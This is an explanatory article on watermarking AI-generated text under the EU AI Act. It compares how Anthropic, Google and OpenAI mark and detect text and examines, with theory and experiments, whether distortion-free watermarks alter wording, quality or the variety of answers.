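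Publicly, OpenAI gave other reasons. A spokesperson quoted by BTW Media said bad actors could get around the watermark and that it might disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers. OpenAI also worried that the watermark could discourage non-native speakers from using AI as a writing aid.

The survey suggests that a company that marks its text voluntarily may lose users who dislike the watermark to a competitor without one. A law that binds every provider removes much of that disadvantage within the EU. Even so, OpenAI was late to watermark text. In August 2026, it was marking images and audio but still described text as a goal. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reported that month that major vendors had already rolled out text watermarks, which was not yet true of OpenAI. OpenAI announced its text watermark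 on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026).

### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do now

The table compares the three companies' arrangements in early December 2026.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A version of SynthID-Text | SynthID-Text | textGrain, its own method |
| Chatbot text | Watermarked worldwide | Watermarked since 2024 | Watermarked in the EU |
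| Text that other companies obtain through the API | Watermarked | Watermarked, according to Google staff | Watermarked if the customer turns it on |
| Who can test a text | Eligible organisations and selected business customers | No public tool | Approved research institutions |

An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies build a model into their own products. Many people who read AI text never visit a chatbot's website, so whether a company marks text from its API matters as much as whether it marks text from its own app.

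Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that support the watermark, including several from well before August 2026. The watermark applies in the Claude apps, in the programming tool Claude Code, through the API, and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic describes no setting for turning it off.

Text from six of the older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or either of two settings that exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. A company that runs Haiku 4.5 at a low temperature to get more predictable answers might therefore publish unmarked text without realising it.

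Google's practice is harder to establish. In a 2026 thread on its developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, the maker of a small EU-based game asked whether text from the Gemini API carried a watermark, and needed the answer for the game's compliance file. A Google employee replied that it did not and that none was planned. After checking with colleagues, the employee corrected this and said that text from the API does carry SynthID, as does text from Google AI Studio and the programming tool Antigravity.

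Other developers asked when the watermarking had started and which models it covered. A staff member later replied only that Google uses SynthID across "multiple modalities" and does not publish activation dates for individual models. Because nobody outside Google knows when the watermarking started, it is also difficult to compare Gemini's writing before and after.

For each token, OpenAI's new method, textGrain, prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities that average out to the original ones. The secret key selects a version, and the software then makes an ordinary random draw from it. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60 per cent and "grey" 40. One version might give them 85 and 15 per cent and another 35 and 65. If the key selects each version half the time, the averages are still 60 and 40.

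The pattern is clearer when the versions are further apart, but the key then determines more of the wording, so less of it is random. OpenAI developed its own method, textGrain, because it wanted more control over this balance between detection and the variety of answers to the same prompt. It found that textGrain identified at least as many marked texts as SynthID, and it plans to release textGrain as open source.

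OpenAI can also adjust the watermark's strength by language. In a test with 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, the detector found the watermark in 69.0 per cent of Spanish texts but only 42.2 per cent of Romanian ones, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in languages with detection rates below 60 per cent, which improved detection. If it does the same in ChatGPT, the watermark will affect word choice more in Romanian than in Spanish.

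API customers anywhere can turn textGrain on for selected models, either for a single project or for their whole organisation. The company that builds a product therefore decides whether to use the watermark. Researchers can also run the same prompts through the same model with and without the watermark and compare the wording, which they cannot do with Claude.

### Detectors and the companies that depend on them

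People can check a suspicious image fairly easily. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* explains how to do so in Gemini, Search and Chrome, and OpenAI has a public website for checking images, audio and PDFs. None of the three companies offers the general public a detector for plain text. The Code allows this for now if verified experts with a legitimate need can get access to one.

Anthropic comes closest to giving detector access to everyone on the Code's list of experts. Its detector is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. In August, the company told Business Insider that it would release a free detector for anyone to use, according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026). Anthropic still plans to widen access. Until it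 does, investor Bill Gurley's objection that Anthropic becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor" if only it can read the watermark still partly applies.

OpenAI's conditions are narrower. Applicants must be research, academic or similar institutions that study where texts come from, how reliable detection is or how people understand the results. A newspaper that only wants to check a leaked letter apparently cannot qualify. That is hard to reconcile with the Code, which names journalists among the eligible experts, although OpenAI considers its policy consistent with its obligations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company kept the detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives.

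Google has the longest experience with text watermarks but seems to offer the least access to detection. Its SynthID Detector website accepts images, video and audio. Google is developing a text detector for Google Cloud customers, with no release date. It has also published an open-source SynthID text detector, but this works only for people who run a model themselves and know their own key. A staff member replying on the forum named no way for authorities or researchers to test text from the Gemini API.

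These restrictions also affect companies that build products on someone else's model. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), many of them will probably need their suppliers' help to comply. One developer on Google's forum is a provider under Article 50 because they offer a WhatsApp assistant for restaurants in Spain. They can rely on Google's watermark but remain responsible for making the text detectable, and Google offers no detector they can refer customers to. OpenAI customers have a similar problem because turning on textGrain does not give them access to the detector. Anthropic gives detector access to some business customers who have to check their own output.

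### Whether companies met the December deadline

Existing systems had to mark their output by 2 December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have met that deadline for text from their main products. Anthropic lists watermark support for all 19 models, although on the same page it still describes the work on older models as in progress. OpenAI now describes the watermark on its help page as part of ChatGPT's text in the EU, two months after announcing a gradual rollout.

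Gaps remain beyond the settings that can weaken the watermark in older Claude models. OpenAI's coverage on Microsoft's Azure cloud varies by model, and OpenAI refers customers to Microsoft for details. The staff correction suggests that Google's API was already marking text in August, but Google has not documented this for each model. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral made the same commitment when they signed the Code, but a signature alone does not establish whether their watermarks were running on 2 December.

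All this evidence comes from the companies themselves and concerns only marking. The record is weaker on the duty to make the output detectable.

### Marking text outside the EU

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text because of an EU law, but it does so worldwide. The company explained in August that it does not "yet have a durable way to scope it by region" and said it would keep looking at other approaches.

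Raschka found this puzzling because the software adds the watermark while the model is running, so Anthropic could apply it only to European users without training a separate model. Someone replied that the AI Act covers Anthropic because it offers Claude on the EU market, and that people in the EU may use its output. The reply explains why Anthropic has to mark text for European users, but not why it would have to mark a letter from one American to another. Under the Commission's Guidelines, incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU should not trigger the duty.

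Two months later, OpenAI chose not to make watermarks a global default, which strengthens Raschka's objection. The company said that starting in one region gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". A company can therefore limit a watermark to Europe, at least for a chatbot whose users have accounts.

It is harder to tell whether Europeans will read the text when a customer uses an API. An American company may use Claude to write product descriptions for a website that Europeans also read, and Anthropic sees only the American customer. OpenAI leaves it to such customers to turn on the watermark, and some will probably forget or not know that they need to. Anthropic's approach avoids this problem, but it also marks a lot of text that no EU rule covers.

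Other critics worried about privacy. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of a "right to private thoughts free of a digital trail". Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation, but it can still reveal that someone used Claude, which they might prefer to keep private.

### Translations and other exempt text

Anthropic also marks translations, which the Commission's Guidelines exempt as minor alterations. It says Claude chooses every word of a translation, so there are as many word choices available for watermarking as in any other text.

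Article 50 does not forbid companies from marking more than it requires. Marking translations is useful when Claude translates another chatbot's article, because the new version carries a watermark even if the original one is lost. But it disadvantages people who write their own texts. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* points out that a press office that drafts a release itself and uses Claude to translate it could end up with a document that carries an AI signature.

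Proofreading is less of a problem than some early reactions suggested. A light grammar check may leave no detectable watermark, as The Next Web acknowledges in an article whose headline said "your proofread email" would be marked. Nearly all the words are still the writer's, and correcting a few commas leaves almost no room for a watermark. The law and the technology therefore lead to the same result for proofreading, but not for translation.

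Source code is exempt, but Anthropic's watermark can still appear in it where the exact wording makes no difference, as in comments. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a step that removes the watermark from exempt text. Removing it would require identifying each exempt request before the model starts to write.

### Open-weight models

All these arrangements depend on the company running the model on its own servers, where it controls how each token is sampled. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls the sampling themselves and can leave out the watermark.

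People who want to watermark an open model can still do so easily. In 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, and Google DeepMind announced in *Introducing SynthID Text* that they were adding SynthID-Text to Transformers, a widely used software library for running such models. The setting is optional, and whoever runs the model chooses the key. Other people can detect the watermark only if that person or company provides a detector, because Google's own key will not work.

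The Next Web calls the marking of open-weight models "close to unenforceable". That is hard to dispute for someone who runs a model on a home computer, but less convincing for a company that offers a public chatbot in the EU, since an authority can require it to add a watermark whichever model it uses. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both publish popular open-weight models, are not on the list of signatories, so the job of marking may fall to the companies that build on their models.

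## Whether a watermark must change the writing

Anthropic says that watermarking does not affect the quality of Claude's output. In August 2026, several critics replied that a company cannot hide a pattern in the choice of words without making the writing worse. The dispute depends partly on what counts as a change. A watermark that preserves the probability of each word can still make a text more repetitive, and one that preserves the probability of each whole text can still make several texts more alike. The table lists four standards, which grow stricter from one token to many texts. The standard for an undetectable watermark is slightly looser than the one for many texts, because it allows differences that no feasible test could find.

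| Standard | What must stay the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The average probability of each possible next token | A text can repeat itself more |
| One text | The average probability of each possible answer | Separate answers can become more alike |
| Many texts | The average probability of each possible set of answers | Nothing in the output as a whole |
| Undetectable | Everything that a feasible test could measure without the key | Only differences too small for such a test to find |

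The standards for one token, one text and many texts come from *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The idea of an undetectable watermark comes from *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023).

### From one token to one text

Aaronson's rule and the non-distortionary setting of SynthID-Text both meet the one-token standard, while green-list watermarks do not.

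Suppose a story contains the words "the weather was cold and" twice, and both times the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60 per cent and "grey" 40 per cent. If the software computes Aaronson's random numbers from the key and the preceding words, it gets the same numbers both times and so picks the same word.

| Words in the two places | No watermark | Same random numbers both times |
|---|---|---|
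| overcast, overcast | 36% | 60% |
| overcast, grey | 24% | 0% |
| grey, overcast | 24% | 0% |
| grey, grey | 16% | 40% |

In each place, "overcast" still appears 60 per cent of the time, so the watermark passes the one-token test. But the unmarked model uses both words in 48 per cent of such stories, and the marked model never does.

Reusing the same random numbers can ruin a text. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) asked the small model Alpaca-7B for 20 possible titles for a paper on watermarking. They used Aaronson's rule but computed the random numbers from only the preceding token. The same separator came before every title, so the same numbers came up each time and the list degenerated into repetition. Using four preceding tokens helped considerably, though some lists were still noticeably repetitive.

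The one-text standard rules this out. It requires the average of *P*ₖ(*x*) over all keys to equal *P*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is the probability that the unmarked model writes the whole text *x* and *P*ₖ(*x*) is the probability with key *k*. SynthID-Text meets this standard by choosing the next token without the watermark when a context repeats within an answer.

Papers can seem to contradict each other because they use "distortion-free" for different standards. Kuditipudi and colleagues say Aaronson's scheme is not distortion-free, while Wu and colleagues call it the first distortion-free watermark. Wu and colleagues assume that the software keeps a list of contexts it has already used, as SynthID-Text does. The Alpaca test shows what can happen without such a list.

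### Why separate answers become more alike

Kuditipudi and colleagues found another way to meet the one-text standard. The provider keeps a secret list of random numbers and uses them in order, one for each token, so a repeated phrase gets new numbers each time. For a single answer no longer than the list, the probabilities exactly match those of the unmarked model.

However, if every answer starts at the top of the list, the same prompt always produces the same answer. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore start each answer at a random place in the list. In most of their experiments the list had 256 entries, which they suggest as a practical length. If a thousand students sent the same essay prompt to a chatbot with such a list, they would receive at most 256 different essays. A student who kept asking for a new version would see the first repeat after about 20 requests on average. Kuditipudi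 and colleagues did not find the similarities between answers noticeable in practice.

A longer list postpones the repeats but slows down detection, because the detector has to find the place in the list that matches the text. To keep *T* answers of *m* tokens each practically independent, the list must be much longer than *m* × *T*². For ten answers of 100 tokens, that means well over 10,000 numbers. On a laptop, the most robust version of the detector took about three seconds to compare a text with a list of 10,000. A million answers of the same length would require well over 100 trillion numbers, and comparing a text with even 100 trillion at that speed would take about a thousand years.

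*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) also criticises an earlier scheme of this type for its limited variety of answers and slow detection. It proposes a design in which the number of possible answers grows exponentially.

Wu and colleagues proved that no watermark that reuses keys can meet the many-texts standard. By "key" they mean everything that determines the random numbers for a token, including the preceding words or the position in a list. Suppose a model answers the same prompt twice with the same key. For the answers to be as independent as they would be without a watermark, the average of *P*ₖ(*x*)² over all keys must equal *P*(*x*)². The average of *P*ₖ(*x*) must also equal *P*(*x*). Both can be true only if *P*ₖ(*x*) is the same for every key, in which case the key has no effect on the text and the watermark can't be detected.

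A weaker watermark makes answers with the same key less alike, but it is harder to detect. Suppose half the keys raise the probability of "overcast" from 60 to 85 per cent and the other half lower it to 35, so the average is still 60. Two answers with the same key would both say "overcast" about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for two unmarked answers and 60 per cent under Aaronson's rule. Wu and colleagues designed a watermark that makes this kind of compromise, which they call the beta-watermark.

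Giving every answer its own secret key would avoid the problem, but the detector would have to try all the keys. If one key produces a false positive with probability *p*, then *M* keys produce at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

If each key has a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, checking a text against 10,000 keys gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one false match. The provider could require stronger evidence before reporting a match, but would then miss more short marked texts.

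A user who presses the retry button wants a different answer, but Wu and colleagues warn that a watermarked model may return the same text. SynthID-Text is less rigid, but Keyvan (2026) points out in *AI text watermarking and quality loss* that its developers acknowledge a similar effect. In the supplement to their *Nature* paper, they state that watermarked answers to the same prompt resemble each other more than unmarked ones do, and that this could lower the quality of a system that generates many answers and selects the best.

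Anthropic compares its watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their rolls from the digits of pi, starting at a random digit, instead of from a die. The game is as unpredictable as any other. The analogy fits the list of Kuditipudi and colleagues better than SynthID-Text, where the key and the last four tokens determine the starting point, so identical openings lead to the same hidden preferences. In Monopoly terms, players who had just made the same few moves would tend to get the same next roll, even in different games.

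### A watermark that no feasible test can find

Christ and colleagues imagine a tester who can send any number of prompts to an unmarked model and to a second model that may or may not be watermarked. The tester can read each answer before deciding on the next prompt. A watermark is undetectable if every efficient testing program *D* is almost equally likely to report a watermark in both cases:

|Pr(*D* reports a watermark in an unmarked model) − Pr(*D* reports one in a marked model)| ≤ negl(λ)

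Here λ is the security parameter, which sets how hard the secret key is to break, and negl(λ) shrinks extremely fast as λ grows. If the watermark made the prose duller, wordier or more repetitive in a way that a program could measure, the tester could use that difference to detect the watermark. An undetectable watermark therefore cannot noticeably reduce quality, unless the definition of quality depends on the secret key.

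The method of Christ and colleagues avoids reusing random numbers by giving each answer a serial number, which it takes from the answer's own opening:

1. The software represents each token as a string of bits and chooses the first bits with ordinary random numbers. It keeps a running total of how surprising they are, adding −log₂ *p* for a bit with probability *p*.
2. When the total reaches λ, the text written so far becomes the serial number *r*.
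3. For each later bit, the software computes a number between 0 and 1 from the secret key, *r* and the bit's position. It writes a 1 if this number is no greater than the model's probability of a 1, and otherwise a 0.
4. The detector does not know where the opening ended, so it tries every possible opening as *r* and checks whether the bits after it fit the key unusually well.

The opening contains so much true randomness that two answers will practically never share one, even if they respond to the same prompt. The scheme therefore avoids the impossibility result of Wu and colleagues, which applies when keys repeat. Their survey describes the scheme's keys as depending only on a token's position. That is true of the simplified version in the paper by Christ and colleagues, but the full version also uses the opening.

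The guarantee means that detection needs a lot of text. If λ is 128 and each token has two bits of entropy, the first 64 tokens carry no watermark. With the 17 bits per token that Christ and colleagues give for GPT-4's vocabulary, the evidence would on average pass their detector's threshold only after roughly 145,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. A smaller λ would shorten this but weaken the guarantee. Christ and colleagues aimed to show that such a watermark is possible, and they did not run experiments.

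They also proved that text in which the model has almost no choice cannot carry an undetectable watermark, because any change would be noticeable, and that under certain assumptions, a user with extensive access to the model can remove any undetectable watermark. Resistance to ordinary edits may be easier to achieve. Golowich and Moitra (2024) looked for undetectable watermarks that survive changes to a fixed share of the text.

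A watermark therefore need not change the writing in any way that a feasible test could detect. But the watermarks in Gemini and Claude, as far as their developers have described them, do not meet this standard, because SynthID-Text makes separate answers more alike.

### The critics' argument

Anthropic first announced the watermark without explaining how it worked, and some readers expected it to use invisible characters. On 14 August it explained the method with an example. After "The weather today was cold and", the choice between "overcast" and "grey" usually matters little to the reader, so a random number determines which one appears, and the watermark changes where that number comes from.

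Many writers took this as an insult. John Gruber replied the next day in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* reports that many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions, though some were more worried that people would wrongly credit their work to AI.

Gruber argues that a watermark determines some word choices, and that no two words have exactly the same meaning. "He leaped at the chance", for example, is not the same sentence as "He jumped at the opportunity". Gruber concludes that a watermark must sometimes cause the model to use a worse word than its best choice, so "by definition it must make text worse". The only exception Gruber allows is that the model may have scored the words wrongly.

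404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* makes a similar case about meaning. It compares two answers from DeepMind's tests, one with "respiratory failure" and one with "cessation of breathing". It argues that a human writer would have reasons for preferring one phrase, even if the writer could not fully explain them.

The claim about meaning is right, because "grey" describes a colour and a mood, while "overcast" describes clouds, and a careful writer may need one and not the other. Anthropic made its case harder by needlessly suggesting that the choice hardly matters. If a watermark preserves the model's probabilities, it does so whether the words are close synonyms or mean quite different things.

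A watermark does settle some word choices, but, as Raschka notes, an unmarked model also draws at random from several likely tokens. Gruber complains that a reader of watermarked text cannot know whether a chatbot wrote "bananas" because it was the best word or because the key favoured it. Readers of unmarked text cannot know this either, since the word may have come from an ordinary random draw.

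### A different word and a worse word

Changing the words does not necessarily make the text worse. Suppose "grey" is worth 10 points in a particular sentence and "overcast" is worth 8, and the model gives them probabilities of 40 and 60 per cent. Without a watermark, the average score is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8 points. Under Aaronson's rule, 40 per cent of keys would produce "grey" and 60 per cent "overcast", so the average is still 8.8. The watermark would switch some readers from "grey" to "overcast", but it would switch just as many from "overcast" to "grey".

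The same reasoning applies to whole texts. If *q*(*x*) is the quality of a text *x*, the average quality of a model's answers is

Σₓ *P*(*x*) *q*(*x*)

A watermark that meets the one-text standard leaves the average probability of every text unchanged, so it also leaves this sum unchanged. This holds for any measure of quality that does not depend on the key, including Gruber's personal taste.

However, the guarantee holds on average over many keys, and a company may use a single key for a long time. Different preceding words produce different random numbers, so the key's effects on word choice largely balance out over varied writing, but they may not for a common phrase. If thousands of answers contain exactly the same words before "overcast" or "grey", one key can favour the same word in most of them.

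Gruber's argument works better against green-list watermarks, the kind Gruber describes by comparing them to a coin that lands on one side 51 per cent of the time. These watermarks make a model choose its most likely word less often on average. SynthID-Text's distortionary setting has a similar effect, but Anthropic's statement that only the source of randomness changes implies that Claude does not use that setting.

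Even a green list makes the text worse only if the likelier word is usually better. It probably is when the alternative is an error or an awkward phrase. This is less clear when both words fit, because a model's probability for a word doesn't measure how well the word suits the writer's purpose. In a poem, for example, a less likely word may be better.

Gruber wants the best possible word at every decision point, which is an objection to random sampling in general. A company could partly satisfy him by always using the model's most likely token. That would rule out a watermark that preserves the probabilities, but it could make longer texts flat and repetitive. 404 Media reached much the same conclusion while writing its article, and conceded that its real objection was to all AI-generated text.

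Some defenders also overstated their case. In a reply that Keyvan quotes, the developer Daniel Jalkut pointed out that reversing the digits of each random number would leave the results just as random. That is true for any single draw, but a watermark also reuses the same random numbers in similar circumstances, and reversing the digits does not. Gruber answered in a follow-up that the claim of unchanged quality could be true but was "highly unlikely" to be. He could have a point even if single answers do not get worse, because a set of answers can become less varied.

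### The defence from Anthropic and the EU

Anthropic has seen no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text in internal testing, and it cites DeepMind's studies with Gemini users and human raters. It also argues that the watermark does not make Claude use words that were not already plausible choices, such as "nubilous" for "overcast". This follows from the method, because a token with almost no probability still has almost no chance of being chosen with the watermark.

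Anthropic's claim that the watermark uses "low-stakes choices" is less convincing. The software uses only probabilities and has no measure of what is at stake. Probabilities can be spread out because several words would do or because the model is uncertain about a fact. If a model assigns a 60 per cent probability to 1643 as the year of a battle and 40 per cent to 1644, the key can determine which year appears, just as it can determine whether the text says "grey" or "overcast". A watermark that preserves the probabilities does not make the wrong year more likely on average, but it can make the same mistake recur more consistently.

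This matters because, as Keyvan notes, some users ask a question several times and trust the most common answer. With the probabilities above, five independent answers would all give the same year only about 9 per cent of the time. If the answers used the same words before the year, Aaronson's rule would make all five agree every time. SynthID-Text keeps some randomness in the choice of words, but it would also make agreement more common, and a user could mistake the extra agreement for confidence.

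Gruber and 404 Media also accuse Anthropic of caring about precision in code but not in prose, because the company says that code carries less of the watermark. The difference comes from the model's probabilities, whether or not the company thinks the wording matters. The next token in code is often nearly certain, while more tokens are plausible in a literary sentence.

Officials and experts in Europe supported Anthropic's position. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Euractiv article in which two co-chairs of the group that drafted the Code of Practice responded to the critics. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at the University of Sheffield, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the limit with major providers and set it at 200 tokens. Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, agreed.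 A Commission spokesperson also rejected the idea that the rules make AI writing worse. In *On AI Text Watermarking*, the text analyst Erz (2026) likewise thought that many arguments in the debate misjudged the watermark's impact or the law's purpose.

In Uuk's paraphrase, Bontcheva links the 200-token limit to the quality of the writing, but the Code's stated reason is that detection is unreliable in shorter texts. A watermark that preserves the probability of each text leaves average quality unchanged at any length, but a 50-token answer gives a detector little evidence.

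The two explanations are consistent if a provider has to make the watermark detectable at any length. With a green list that covers half the vocabulary, a detector with a threshold of 4 needs 64 per cent green tokens in a text of 200 tokens, but 78 per cent in a text of 50. To reach 78 per cent, the provider would have to favour green tokens much more strongly, and the writing could suffer. On this reading, the exemption spares providers from using such a strong watermark in short answers.

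Taken literally, though, Bontcheva's statement would help the critics. The Code allows companies to leave short texts unmarked but does not require it. If a watermark did damage short texts, the 200-token limit would protect readers only when companies chose to use the exemption. The limit also does not show that longer texts are unaffected, so the defenders have to rely on the properties of the particular watermark and on experiments to show that.

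### Words chosen for someone else's purpose

One objection would apply even to an undetectable watermark. Gruber finds it "patently offensive" that anything other than the user's needs should influence the text a chatbot writes for them. In *You Gotta Fight For Your Write*, the former technology reporter M.G. Siegler objects to Anthropic manipulating its output at all, even in private chats that nobody else will read, and considers it worse if the user does not notice. A better watermark cannot resolve this objection, because a key that serves other people's purposes would still influence whether the chatbot calls the weather "grey" or "overcast".

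The best reply is that the user's needs affect the wording through the prompt, which shapes the model's probabilities, and never influenced the random draw. A watermark that preserves those probabilities, but replaces the ordinary random number with one computed from a key, gives the user's needs as much weight as before. A user who wants more suitable wording needs a better model or several drafts to choose from. A watermark can have a real drawback when the user asks for several drafts, because they may be more alike.

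This reply answers the complaint about wording, but not the one about control. Unlike an ordinary random number, the key lets someone else recognise the text later, perhaps against the user's wishes. The Monopoly players have the same chances of winning with the digits of pi, but they may still mind that someone who sees their moves can work out which game they played. A user could make the same complaint about a company that kept a copy of every answer, even though keeping copies does not change the wording.

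## Experiments on wording, variety and quality

In theory, a watermark that preserves the average probability of every answer leaves average quality unchanged. Experiments are needed to test whether this holds for working software with a fixed key, and to measure how much the watermark reduces variety across answers. The largest experiment is Google's test with Gemini users. Anthropic has published no figures from its own internal tests, so it relies on Google's test as evidence for Claude too.

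### Google's tests with users and raters

Before introducing the watermark in Gemini in 2024, Google sent a random fraction of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without a watermark. Users could rate any response with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses and found that, with the watermark, the share of ratings that were thumbs-up was 0.01 per cent higher and the share that were thumbs-down was 0.02 per cent lower. Both differences were well within the range expected by chance.

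The two shares add up to 100 per cent, so in percentage points one would have to rise by as much as the other fell. The published figures are therefore presumably relative changes. Relative changes would match these figures if about two thirds of the ratings were positive.

The test used real questions and assigned them at random, which makes its result hard to dismiss. But its precision depends on the number of ratings, not the number of responses, and most users never rate an answer. If users rated one response in a hundred, each group would have about 100,000 ratings, and the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.4 percentage points, which is still small enough to rule out any large drop in satisfaction.

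Users who give an answer a thumbs-up are mostly rating whether it was useful. Someone who asked how to descale a kettle has little reason to complain that the answer used "thoroughly" twice, and never sees what the model would have written without a watermark. A small shift in style could therefore affect millions of answers without changing the ratings.

Google also ran a smaller test in which people compared answers side by side. Gemma 7B-IT, a small open model, answered 3,000 requests for explanations from ELI5, a public collection. For each request, raters saw one marked and one unmarked answer and compared their grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. Dathathri and colleagues found no significant preference on any of the five, whether or not they counted ties. They also found no significant difference in perplexity or in scores on standard benchmarks.

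With 3,000 comparisons and no ties, the margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points, so raters could have preferred the unmarked answers by 51 to 49 without the test detecting it. None of the five criteria is about style itself, and results for explanations a few sentences long are weak evidence about short stories. Keyvan adds that raters in these tests judged single responses, while people use chatbots in long exchanges and often ask for another version. Raters who see one marked answer at a time cannot tell whether marked answers resemble each other.

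Both tests used SynthID-Text's non-distortionary setting and older models. Larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next tokens, which would leave a watermark fewer choices to influence. The results may therefore overstate the effect on a current model, but nobody has published a repeat of the tests on one.

### Whether readers can pick out the marked answer

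In August 2026, critics of Claude's watermark expected it to produce odd word choices. The blogger Goedecke tested this informally in *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*. His quiz had ten questions, each with three answers from the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Readers had to pick the one answer in each set that carried a SynthID-Text watermark. Random guessing would average 3.33 correct answers.

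The order of the answers may have inflated the first 278 participants' average score of 3.92 out of 10. The marked answer was option A in six of the ten questions, so anyone who always clicked the first option scored 6. After Goedecke reshuffled the answers, 73 new participants averaged 3.4. The average was 3.44 after about 4,700 attempts.

With that many attempts, an average of 3.44 is too far above the 3.33 expected from guessing to be chance. Goedecke suspects that some people clicked A throughout, which earned 4 points in the new order. About one participant in six would have had to do this to explain the whole gap. Even if some readers did notice a difference, participants overall found the marked answer only about 34 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The quiz was easy to manipulate. Everyone also judged the same thirty answers, so it would have missed an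 effect that appears only in some kinds of text.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) reached a similar result in a more formal outside test, reported in *Watermarks Without Verification*. They ran the public SynthID-Text code on two open-weight models. On prose, adding the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed, the starting number for ordinary sampling. Unmarked answers also differ from one another when the seed changes, so a difference no larger than that gives no reason to blame the watermark.

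These results fit the rating that Puccetti gave watermarks in the study for the European Commission. The study's scale for text quality has five levels:

| Level | Effect on the text |
|---|---|
| Disruptive | People cannot read it |
| Strong impact | People notice the change, and quality clearly suffers |
| Sensitive impact | People notice the change, but quality does not necessarily suffer |
| Mild impact | The text changes, but people do not notice |
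| Distribution preserving | The model's probabilities stay the same |

Puccetti rated watermarks as a group as having "mild impact" because not all of them preserve the model's probabilities. The study suggests that providers should publish how much the watermark changes the average likelihood a language model assigns to their texts. This figure would be easy to produce, but it can hide a loss of variety.

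### Vocabulary and repetition

Researchers often measure variety within a text by counting the distinct pairs of neighbouring words and dividing by the total number of pairs. "The cat saw the cat" has four pairs, three of them distinct, so it scores 0.75. Other measures count how often longer sequences recur. Souverain lists these measures of variety along with the usual measures of quality, such as perplexity for text that continues a passage and another language model's ratings for answers to instructions.

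Several studies from 2026 apply such counts to multi-bit watermarks, which encode a short message in the text, such as a model version number, instead of only marking it as AI-generated. These watermarks constrain the wording more than those in Claude or Gemini, but they use related methods.

*MirrorMark* hid 36 bits in 300-token texts. With tournament sampling, the method behind SynthID-Text, the texts had almost the same share of distinct word pairs and the same rate of repetition as unmarked ones. With Aaronson's rule they were slightly less varied, which fits that rule's greater rigidity. GPT-4o's ratings of coherence, clarity, naturalness and overall quality showed no loss with either method.

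*WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) reports that one setting of a new watermark made texts more repetitive than unmarked ones but also lowered their perplexity, which normally counts as better quality. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so repetition can lower perplexity. The paper still describes the texts as fluent and attributes part of the drop to safer, more probable wording. A provider that followed Puccetti's suggestion and published only likelihoods could report such a change as an improvement.

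On the study's measure of diversity, human texts scored 8.50 and unmarked texts from the open model Llama 3 8B scored about 7.7. A language model's text can thus be less varied than human text even without a watermark, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a watermark is the cause.

*Look It Up* (2026) found the opposite effect. Its watermark strongly favours certain words, and the marked texts were more diverse and less repetitive than the unmarked ones, though their perplexity was higher. A language model that judged reviews and social media posts rated both versions about equally and found the marked ones slightly more authentic. However, the marked and unmarked texts came from different decoding settings, so the watermark may not have caused these differences. It could plausibly increase diversity, because a bonus for some words can push a model away from its most predictable phrasing.

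A watermark can therefore make text more or less varied, depending on how it works. In the green-list experiments of 2023, there was more repetition when only one preceding token determined the list, and little when several did.

Older studies reported much larger losses than these. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) cites 2024 work by Ajith and colleagues and by Molenda and colleagues, and puts the typical loss at 10 to 20 per cent of accuracy on practical tasks and 5 to 15 per cent of text quality. Losses of that size would probably have shown up in Google's benchmark tests, so these figures are a poor guide to SynthID-Text's non-distortionary setting. Watermarks that change the model's probabilities may still cause such losses.

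### Several answers to the same question

The clearest drawback of SynthID-Text is that it makes answers to the same question more alike. Dathathri and colleagues found that Aaronson's rule does this too, but that SynthID-Text preserved more variety for the same level of detection.

Keyvan describes a small test by the consultant Natzir Turrado, who ran SynthID-Text on an open model with the settings from the *Nature* paper. Turrado asked the model five times for an account of a memorable visit to a seaside town. With the watermark, four answers opened almost identically, with a heart that "still sings" or "still dances" at the memory of a quaint coastal town. Without it, three of the answers opened in different ways.

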